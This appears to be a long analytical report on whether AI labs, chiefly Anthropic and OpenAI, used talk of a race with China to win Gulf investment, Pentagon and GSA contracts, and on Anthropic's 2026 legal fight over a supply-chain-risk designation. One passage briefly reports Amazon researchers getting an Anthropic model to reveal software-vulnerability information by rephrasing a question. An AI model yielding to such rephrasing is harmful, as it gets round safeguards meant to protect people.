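Amodei had already addressed Gulf investment in a 2025 memo to his staff, which Wired obtained and The Intercept quotes. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He conceded that the investment would benefit "dictators" and give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. But he wrote that the company would gain "a very large benefit" from the capital. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache" caused by "very stupid" commentators who did not understand the issues.

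Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who broadly supports restricting chip exports to China, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments look like "a cynical policy position". But the memo is some evidence against this. Amodei called Gulf rulers dictators in private, so the dislike of autocracy in his public writing does not seem to be feigned, though he showed that he would compromise on it for enough money.

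Amodei can also defend MGX's investment on the merits. In his 2026 essay he ranked undemocratic countries without frontier labs well below China as a threat, because they cannot develop the most capable AI themselves. Owning shares in Anthropic does not give them that ability, and The Intercept accepts that MGX's stake is probably small. Amodei could add that Anthropic needs the money to stay at the frontier, and that the world is safer if it does. But this reasoning could justify taking money from almost anyone.

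Anthropic's rules for customers are harder to defend. It barred Chinese-owned companies partly because the Chinese government could force them to share data or help its intelligence services. The same worry seems to apply to MGX and the AI company G42, both chaired by Tahnoon, the Emirates' national security adviser. Yet internet records suggest that both companies have set up their systems so that staff can use Claude.

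Tokson attributes Anthropic's patriotic language to a wish to avoid regulation. This explanation fits OpenAI's 2025 submission better than it fits Anthropic, which supported state safety laws that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

### Critics of the premises

Soon after Amodei first described the entente, Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars*, which called the strategy a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose as soon as anyone finishes. He thinks companies will build AGI before anyone has learned to control it, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for doing so. If companies claimed to have secret plans, he would conclude that they were lying, because a company with a real plan would want its rivals to be able to control AGI too, in case one of them won the race.

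Tegmark says little about motives beyond noting that tobacco and oil companies also found creative arguments against regulation. He does address the opposite suspicion, that Amodei and other chief executives exaggerate AI's dangers to impress investors. He replies that independent academics give the same warnings, as do whistleblowers who have risked their stock options.

Tegmark wants each country to set rules for AI instead of racing. The rules would allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific tasks, and forbid AGI until its makers can offer quantitative guarantees. Regulators already demand such guarantees for nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001 per cent a year. He expects the United States and China to adopt these rules out of self-interest, as they did with rules for drugs and aircraft, and then to press the rest of the world to follow.

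Amodei rejects the premise that AI will escape control by default, and thinks AI is too valuable economically and militarily for anyone to persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing it. Tegmark's plan requires leaders in both countries to believe that AGI would destroy them too, but it does not depend on persuading them to make a sacrifice. There was little sign of this belief in Beijing in 2024, though the warning about human survival in the Communist Party's theory journal in November 2026 makes it somewhat less far-fetched.

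A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether permanent dictatorship or loss of control is more likely, and guessed that Amodei considers dictatorship much more likely if nobody acts to prevent it. But a government can use superintelligence to oppress people only if it can control the superintelligence. If Tegmark is right that nobody can, an authoritarian victory and a democratic one would both end in loss of control.

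Others object to the strategy as foreign policy. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs said the word "entente" recalled the rival alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the same critic complains that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and both end up arming. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations, but a coalition that aims to outclass China militarily would probably alarm Beijing anyway.

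Ding, who studies how technologies spread, accuses Anthropic of dogmatism and questions seven of its assumptions, starting with the timetable. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has kept hearing that AGI is two years away. He points out that Amodei predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 in his DeepSeek essay, while Anthropic now writes about 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI that arrives in 2027 will also "have arrived" by 2028. The acceleration that outside testers measured at Anthropic by October 2026 has made his scepticism about capabilities harder to sustain.

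His second objection has held up better. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and that its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology, and even a team of three OpenAI engineers who had AI write all their code had to spend every Friday for a time cleaning up its mistakes. Amodei partly agrees, writing in January that many of AI's effects on society might come a few years after the technology itself.

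Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, and he finds that the Chinese military uses civilian technology less efficiently than the American military does.

If Ding is right about the pace, the case for export controls weakens. The controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, and over ten years or more it would have time to do so, while American companies would lose a huge market. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes a similar argument. Amodei answers that China is determined to make its own chips in any case, so selling it American ones would only help it in the meantime. He would oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further off.

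Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would improve safety. He cites a theoretical study in which adding competitors to an AI race increased the danger under some conditions and reduced it under others. He also thinks tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation with China that Anthropic says it wants. He concedes that the controls may still be justified, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

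### The officials behind the chip controls

Ding complains that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work at Anthropic or hope to. Some of them helped make the policy the paper defends.

Transformer, citing Wired, traces the key work on the 2022 controls to Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and others who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. They included Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND. Matheny later led RAND, and a RAND draft gave Amodei the entente idea. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

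Concern about AI was only one reason for the export controls. In 2021 and 2022, officials' general worry about misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way. That same August, the administration told Nvidia it would need licences to export its two best AI chips.

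The White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Several former officials told Wired that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to the outcome, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

Chhabra then moved to Anthropic and testified to a Senate subcommittee as the company's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Ding writes that several other former Biden officials who shaped AI policy also work there. Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined the company in 2025. Amodei also thanked two people outside the company, Buchanan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, for comments on his 2026 essay. Not all of these people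 talk about a race that America must win. Cuéllar has co-written that the real winner of the US–China race is AI itself, and that "we're nowhere near ready".

These moves do not show that Anthropic bought the 2022 policy. Chhabra backed the controls as an official, when Anthropic was about a year old and had no commercial product, so his later salary cannot explain his view. Anthropic seems to have hired him because he already agreed with it and knew how Washington worked. There is no evidence that he expected such a job while in government. Officials today have more reason to think about one, because they can see that defending the controls may lead to a well-paid post at a frontier lab.

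The moves do show that CSET, RAND, the Biden White House and Anthropic did not reach their views independently. Some of the same people worked at several of these organisations, and one foundation funded two of them. Their agreement about China is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four groups with separate staff and funding. Hiring may also reduce criticism, since a China specialist who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to keep quiet about the flaws in its paper. Ding says he expected the paper to provoke more debate than it did in its first two weeks.

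## Defence and government contracts, 2024–2025

Government contracts are the most direct reward a frontier lab could expect for warning the US government about China. At the start of 2024, OpenAI banned military use of its products. By the end of September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and each was offering its AI to federal agencies for a dollar or less. The payments on record are too small to explain much of the labs' talk of a race with China, but the contracts also brought benefits beyond those payments.

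### The first military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), OpenAI then rewrote the policy and dropped "military and warfare" without announcing it. The new policy still banned using its products to hurt people or to "develop or use weapons". A spokesperson first said that OpenAI wanted clearer rules, and later that it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quotes the company as saying that nobody could tell whether the old ban on "military" uses covered such work. That may be true, but OpenAI could have made an exception for cyber defence instead of dropping the whole ban.

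Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not directly help develop weapons. According to Fortune (2024), reports that OpenAI was working on software for the Pentagon appeared a week after the change.

In June 2024 Anthropic made two of its Claude models available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service, and wrote exceptions to its usual terms into its contracts with selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for instance to uncover human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, but still could not use it for weapons design, disinformation, censorship or malicious cyber operations. Anthropic justified the exceptions on peaceful grounds, writing that early warning of military activity could open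 "a window for diplomacy".

That November, Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Palantir, a data company that does much of its business with the military. In a press release, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (Business Wire), the companies offered defence and intelligence agencies Claude inside Palantir's software, on systems accredited for secret information. They gave no price. Anthropic's head of sales said that Claude would improve intelligence analysis and help officials make decisions, and Palantir's technology chief promised "decision advantage".

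OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on 4 December 2024, again without disclosing a price. It planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone attacks so that American and allied forces could detect and respond to drones faster. Altman said this would protect American troops. *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (ASDNews, 2024) also warned that the United States could lose its technological edge if it "cedes ground" in an accelerating race with China. Anduril published this release, so the warning may reflect its views more than OpenAI's. But the partnership itself is close to what Suchman predicted, since drone-detection software is useful mainly to those who have to shoot drones down.

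### The Pentagon agreements

On 6 June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information, without publishing a price. Some of these agencies were already using the models. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that the models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at reading intelligence documents and strategically important languages. It said it had responded to customers' needs and tested the models as rigorously as its others.

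Ten days later, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wanted prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) wrote mostly about the enterprise side. It mentioned health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence, and said it wanted to free public servants from paperwork. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that the office wanted AI agents to take over mundane tasks, so OpenAI's description of the early work may have been fair, if selective.

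On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI and listed OpenAI's alongside them. Each company could receive up to $200 million to develop AI agents for various military and office tasks. The CDAO's head, Doug Matty, said that AI helped the department to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". Anthropic agreed to build prototypes on the department's data and to help it anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Anthropic justified the work by arguing that democracies had to keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse.

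### What the ceilings were worth

A contract ceiling is the most that a government agreement can pay. The government legally commits, or "obligates", money in stages and may stop well short of the ceiling. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Pentagon also announced a contract for new aircraft electronics with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and obligated less than $9 million of it. It obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1 per cent of the award's announced value.

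OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, and the Pentagon expected the work to take about 13 months. If paid in full, the agreement would have brought in roughly $185 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which was then running at about $10 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense. Anthropic's agreement had the same ceiling over two years, or $100 million a year.

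The actual figure seems to be far lower. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that the Pentagon had obligated only $2 million by the end of March 2026, an amount OpenAI took in about every two hours at its 2025 rate. The department had also extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Breaking Defense had thought that OpenAI's award compared well with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread their headline value over many years and guarantee little of it.

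The database may not show everything the military pays for OpenAI's technology, because Microsoft also resells it, and OpenAI's record doesn't show what the other three companies received. But even the maximum value of Anthropic's contract was probably less than the several hundred million dollars it says it gave up by refusing Chinese-controlled customers. A company that wanted only immediate revenue would have done better to sell to those customers than to the Pentagon.

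### AI for a dollar

The companies then offered their products to the rest of the government for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged the deals.

| Announced | Product | Price per agency | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 for a year | To help public servants and deliver Trump's AI Action Plan |
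| 12 August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude, for all three branches of government | $1 for up to a year | To maintain America's "competitive advantage" and serve the public better |
| 21 August 2025 | Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47, through 2026 | To modernise government and support the Action Plan |
| 25 September 2025 | xAI's Grok | $0.42 for 18 months | To help government innovate faster |

Altman and Amodei gave their reasons in two GSA press releases (GSA, 2025; GSA, 2025). GSA (2025) set out Google's terms, and Google's head of public-sector business explained them in *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025). GSA (2025) called xAI's offer the cheapest and longest so far.

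A company that charges a government 42 cents is not trying to make money from the sale, and sources told FedScoop that the prices seemed intended to speed up adoption and push officials to approve AI tools more quickly. OpenAI later reached a paid agreement, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, that gives agencies ChatGPT at half price for 27 months and charges them for what they use. A GSA official said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to buy it. About 3.5 million federal employees had gained access to AI through the cheap offers, and people who have used a product for a year are more likely to want to keep it. But the new agreement includes no minimum order, so its value to OpenAI is still uncertain.

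### Rewards beyond the price

Access to classified systems may be worth more than any of the early payments. A company cannot sell AI for secret work until it has approved systems to run it on. Few companies have them, and Anthropic got around this by using Palantir's. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to put AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). DW reported that the Pentagon's main AI platform had attracted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months. A supplier without access to such systems cannot compete for those users.

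A small first agreement can also lead to a larger one. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed "prototype other transaction agreements", which avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can sometimes order the finished product without holding a new competition. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton won a contract worth up to $96 million in this way on the same day that OpenAI received its award. OpenAI's later agreement was smaller. A second HigherGov record shows that in October 2025 US Cyber Command gave it a one-year, $3.5 million agreement for training on an AI platform. This was still more than the Pentagon had committed in total under the $200 million agreement.

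Contracts may also protect a company politically, since officials who depend on its product have a reason to avoid harming it. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's companies' government contracts (Fortune, 2025). The Pentagon gave xAI its award the next month. When xAI made its 42-cent offer in September, Musk said he looked forward to working with Trump, according to Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025). Selling to the government thus gave Musk a way back into favour, although Trump had already been able to use the contracts to threaten him. Anthropic encountered the same risk in 2026, when its own agreement broke down.

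Government work can help an AI company win other customers by making it more credible. A bank unsure whether Claude is safe for confidential records may be reassured that intelligence agencies use it for secrets. Anthropic also used its reputation for caution to sell to the government, telling Pentagon staff and the public that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. The Fudan analysis goes further and treats both Anthropic's military work and the limits it set on that work as brand-building. The commercial benefit is real, but a company that sincerely cared about safety would gain it too.

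These advantages are hard to price, and nobody has published an estimate of their value to any of the four companies. The companies' willingness to give away a year's service suggests that they expected something valuable in return. GSA puts the government's savings from AI agreements at about $1.4 billion. The companies gave up less than that, because agencies would have bought much less at full price.

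### Which came first?

If companies talked about a race in order to win contracts, the talk should generally have come before the contracts. The table lists both for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date | Statements about China or democratic leadership | Changes of policy and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | Altman tells intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project and asks for billions | |
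| January 2024 | | OpenAI drops its ban on military use |
| June 2024 | | Anthropic allows foreign intelligence analysis |
| July 2024 | Altman's article on democratic and authoritarian AI | |
| October 2024 | Amodei's entente essay; OpenAI's statement that democracies should lead | |
| November 2024 | | Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon |
| December 2024 | The warning about China in the Anduril release | OpenAI's partnership with Anduril |
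| January 2025 | Amodei's article calling for tighter export controls | |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan | |
| June 2025 | | Claude Gov; OpenAI's Pentagon agreement |
| July 2025 | Anthropic's call for democracies to keep their lead | Anthropic's Pentagon agreement |
| August 2025 | Amodei's remark about competitive advantage | OpenAI's and Anthropic's $1 offers |

Altman's 2017 pitch came years before OpenAI had anything to sell to the military. But OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules on national security work before their leaders published their best-known arguments about democracies and AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) covered Altman's article six months after OpenAI had dropped its ban, and Amodei's essay came four months after Anthropic made its exceptions. So both companies were already interested in government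 customers when the public campaign began, though the largest awards came later.

Whether the companies mentioned China also depended on the occasion. China was central to OpenAI's March 2025 policy submission but absent from its announcement of a Pentagon agreement three months later. Anthropic left China out of its announcements about Palantir and Claude Gov, and its statement on its own Pentagon agreement referred only to authoritarian misuse. These omissions are weak evidence against the idea that the race claim was mainly a way to sell products, because salespeople would have had an obvious reason to use it in such announcements. But press releases are partly for employees and ordinary customers, some of whom dislike military work. If either company used China to win over Pentagon buyers, it would have done so in meetings that left no public record.

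Anthropic's reasons for military work changed between 2024, when it wrote about trafficking and diplomacy, and 2025, when it wrote about keeping a technological lead. It was also loosening its limits on Claude's use. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let the military use Claude to carry out cyber operations with a human involved. Agencies could also ask Claude for recommendations as well as analysis on foreign intelligence, create material for war games and training, and experiment with possible new uses under the plan.

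Motivated reasoning would produce a change of view that suits a new customer. The source told Axios that Anthropic was reconsidering because AI had become more capable and reliable, which was true. By then Amodei had published the entente essay and DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese companies were, so Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon for its new language.

Even if every contract had followed a speech, that would not show that the speeches won the contracts. Six of the statements in the table fall between July 2024 and March 2025, so almost any agreement during the following months would have come soon after one of them. Announcement dates can also mislead. Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership about a month after Amodei's essay, but they had probably been negotiating for some time, so the essay is unlikely to have prompted it. Amodei could still have had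 such deals in mind when he wrote the essay.

The government's own worries about China may explain both the talk and the contracts. On 24 October 2024 the White House published a memorandum on using AI for national security. OpenAI (2024) welcomed it the same day, writing that democracies should continue to lead and that the new framework could make more government work possible. Officials who are worried about China will want military AI, and companies that hope to supply it will adopt the officials' concerns. The companies' talk might then have had no effect on what the Pentagon bought. Internal emails, or the Pentagon's reasons for choosing its suppliers, would be much better evidence than timing.

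### Google and xAI

Google and xAI are also useful comparisons because they relied less on the argument that a careful or democratic developer must come first. Google's comments on the Action Plan mentioned competition between countries, but unlike Anthropic, neither company built its public case for military work around safety and democratic leadership.

Google and xAI received the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly (2025), announcing Google's agreement, emphasised the company's long collaboration with the Pentagon. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted that the choice of xAI was more surprising, because its Grok chatbot had just been in the news for promoting Nazi ideology. If the Pentagon had been rewarding a reputation for safety, xAI should have done worse than Anthropic. In August and September, Google and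 xAI offered agencies lower prices and longer terms than OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the race argument does not seem to have brought the companies that used it better commercial terms there either.

This is fairly good evidence that no company needed the safety-based version of the race argument to get a Pentagon agreement in 2025. The evidence is limited because it covers only four companies, and their shared ceiling does not show how much each was paid. Other factors may also have made up for xAI's reputation. Musk had led the administration's cost-cutting drive earlier that year, and Google's parent company had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

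The comparison also cannot show whether the race argument helped all four companies. If Altman and Amodei helped persuade Washington that it needed frontier AI to stay ahead of China, the Pentagon might have bought more from every supplier, including those that had stayed quiet. By 2025, though, officials hardly needed persuading. When GSA announced its deal with xAI, the official in charge of federal purchasing said it would help fulfil Trump's promise that "America will win the global AI race", as ExecutiveGov reported.

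The companies that had pressed the race argument on the Pentagon longest were not known for worrying about AI risk. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was calling for more military spending on AI. Like Anthropic's figure, that is a ceiling, but it is 50 times as large. Karp left out the reasons for caution that Amodei included in his version of the argument, and those reasons soon brought Anthropic into conflict with its new customer.

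## Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War

In autumn 2025 the Department of War wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use the model. Anthropic dropped all but two. By March 2026 the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department had declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic gave up a government contract and put far more money at risk, which is hard to explain if it had talked about China mainly to win such contracts.

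### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been loosening its terms for the military since 2024. By January 2026, the terms allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI would attack people without a human making the decision.

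The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Amodei explained his refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not have prevented such surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

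Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter the model or shut it down once the military had it. The department had operated under both limits since 2024, and during that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. It was hard to reconcile calling Claude a danger to the military with forcing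 Anthropic to supply it because the military needed it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War and other agencies that relied on Claude had six months to replace it. A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

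The United States typically reserves the supply chain risk designation for companies from countries it sees as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The measure is meant for foreign saboteurs, but the government applied it to Anthropic, which had spent more than a year warning about China.

The formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems but did not bar contractors from doing other business with it. The department justified the designation in a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced it. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic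 received the letter, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Amodei attacked the deal in a staff memo that The Information published on 4 March. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and called much of what they said about it lies. He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump", according to The Daily Beast. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his judgement of the deal's terms needs independent support.

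OpenAI's deal with the department fits the charge that companies use talk of China to win contracts. OpenAI had relied heavily on such talk in 2025, and it took the work that Anthropic would not do on the department's terms. The deal fits a sincere belief just as well, since anyone who thinks the United States must outpace China would probably want its military to have the best models.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

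### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had excluded it under two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled that Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what the supply-chain law allowed. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

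Lin relied heavily on the government's behaviour. Nobody at the department had raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. In court the government largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Since April the government had also been discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, to protect critical software. The National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports.

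The other case, which concerned a 2018 procurement security law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion 2–1. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

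The government's best argument is that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses, as Thayer (2026) contends in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. This argument doesn't depend on believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. It is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor to do business with Anthropic.

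On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

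The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the department to keep Claude out of its systems. Lin's ruling, which was still in force after that decision, blocks the president's wider order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

### The export restriction of June 2026

In June the Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking both offline. Four weeks earlier, it had published its call for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

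The restriction reportedly began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models would reveal the same things without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for a model that writes secure code. Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, but it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

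Hegseth used the occasion to say that every passing day proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from the department "forever". The Commerce Department, which had a separate security concern, imposed the restriction, so his remark does not show that it was part of the same quarrel. The restriction did not last long, and Anthropic resolved the disagreement with the administration on 30 June, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026).

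The episode is evidence against the idea that warning about China earns a company protection in Washington. Anthropic had given such warnings for longer and in more detail than most of its competitors, and the government still stopped it from selling its best products for more than two weeks. The episode is not evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere, because the company did not choose to lose those sales.

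### What Anthropic risked and what it lost

The agreement was small compared with the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors in the month it refused Hegseth's terms, but the threatened penalties were much larger.

| At stake | Anthropic's exposure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 agreement | At most $200 million over two years | Accounts conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended |
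| Sales to defence contractors and other customers linked to the department | A loss of 50 to 100 per cent if all the measures stood | Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models |
| Total revenue in 2026 | A loss of "multiple billions of dollars" if all the measures stood | Annual revenue had reached $81 billion by October |
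| Investors' confidence | Investors contacted Anthropic with concerns in March | Anthropic raised $65 billion in May |

Even if "multiple billions" means only $2 billion, that is ten times the contract ceiling. Anthropic made the estimate while asking a judge for emergency relief, which gave it a reason to make the harm look large, but the government did not rebut the figure.

In a March statement, Anthropic reassured customers that the designation "plainly applies only" to work done directly under the department's contracts. That reassurance concerned only the formal letter. The estimate of billions in losses that Anthropic gave the court had a wider scope, because it assumed that all the measures would stand, including Hegseth's ban on any commercial dealings.

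Before Lin's order, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic as a whole kept growing, and its May funding round gave it an expected valuation of $965 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). The government cited the rising valuation as a sign that its measures had done no lasting harm. Lin replied that the injunction had restored the earlier situation, so the figures were not evidence of what would have happened without it. The same objection applies to Anthropic's revenue. A loss of $2 billion would be less than 3 per cent of $81 billion, but Anthropic could not have known in February that it would grow so fast or that a judge would step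 in within a month, so the risk it took is better evidence of what it believed than its eventual loss.

### Did the refusal disprove the charge?

The refusal most weakens the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic talked about China to get government money. When it had to choose between the money and its two limits, Anthropic kept the limits, even though Hegseth had already told it what the penalties would be. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because a company that did not mean what it said would have been less likely to do it.

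Amodei may have expected milder consequences. Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, so they could have been a bluff, and Anthropic could reasonably expect to win in court. The company was also still trying to save the contract. Amodei wanted the department's business but not on its terms, and he kept exchanging drafts with Michael until 4 March, after the president had denounced the company.

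Anthropic also kept making the race argument after the argument had stopped helping it sell to the Pentagon. It published its fullest case for beating China, the 2028 paper, on 14 May, about ten weeks after the designation. If Anthropic had made the argument only to win Pentagon business, it would have had little reason to publish the paper. It could still have had other motives, because export controls would still have held back its Chinese competitors and other agencies were still possible customers.

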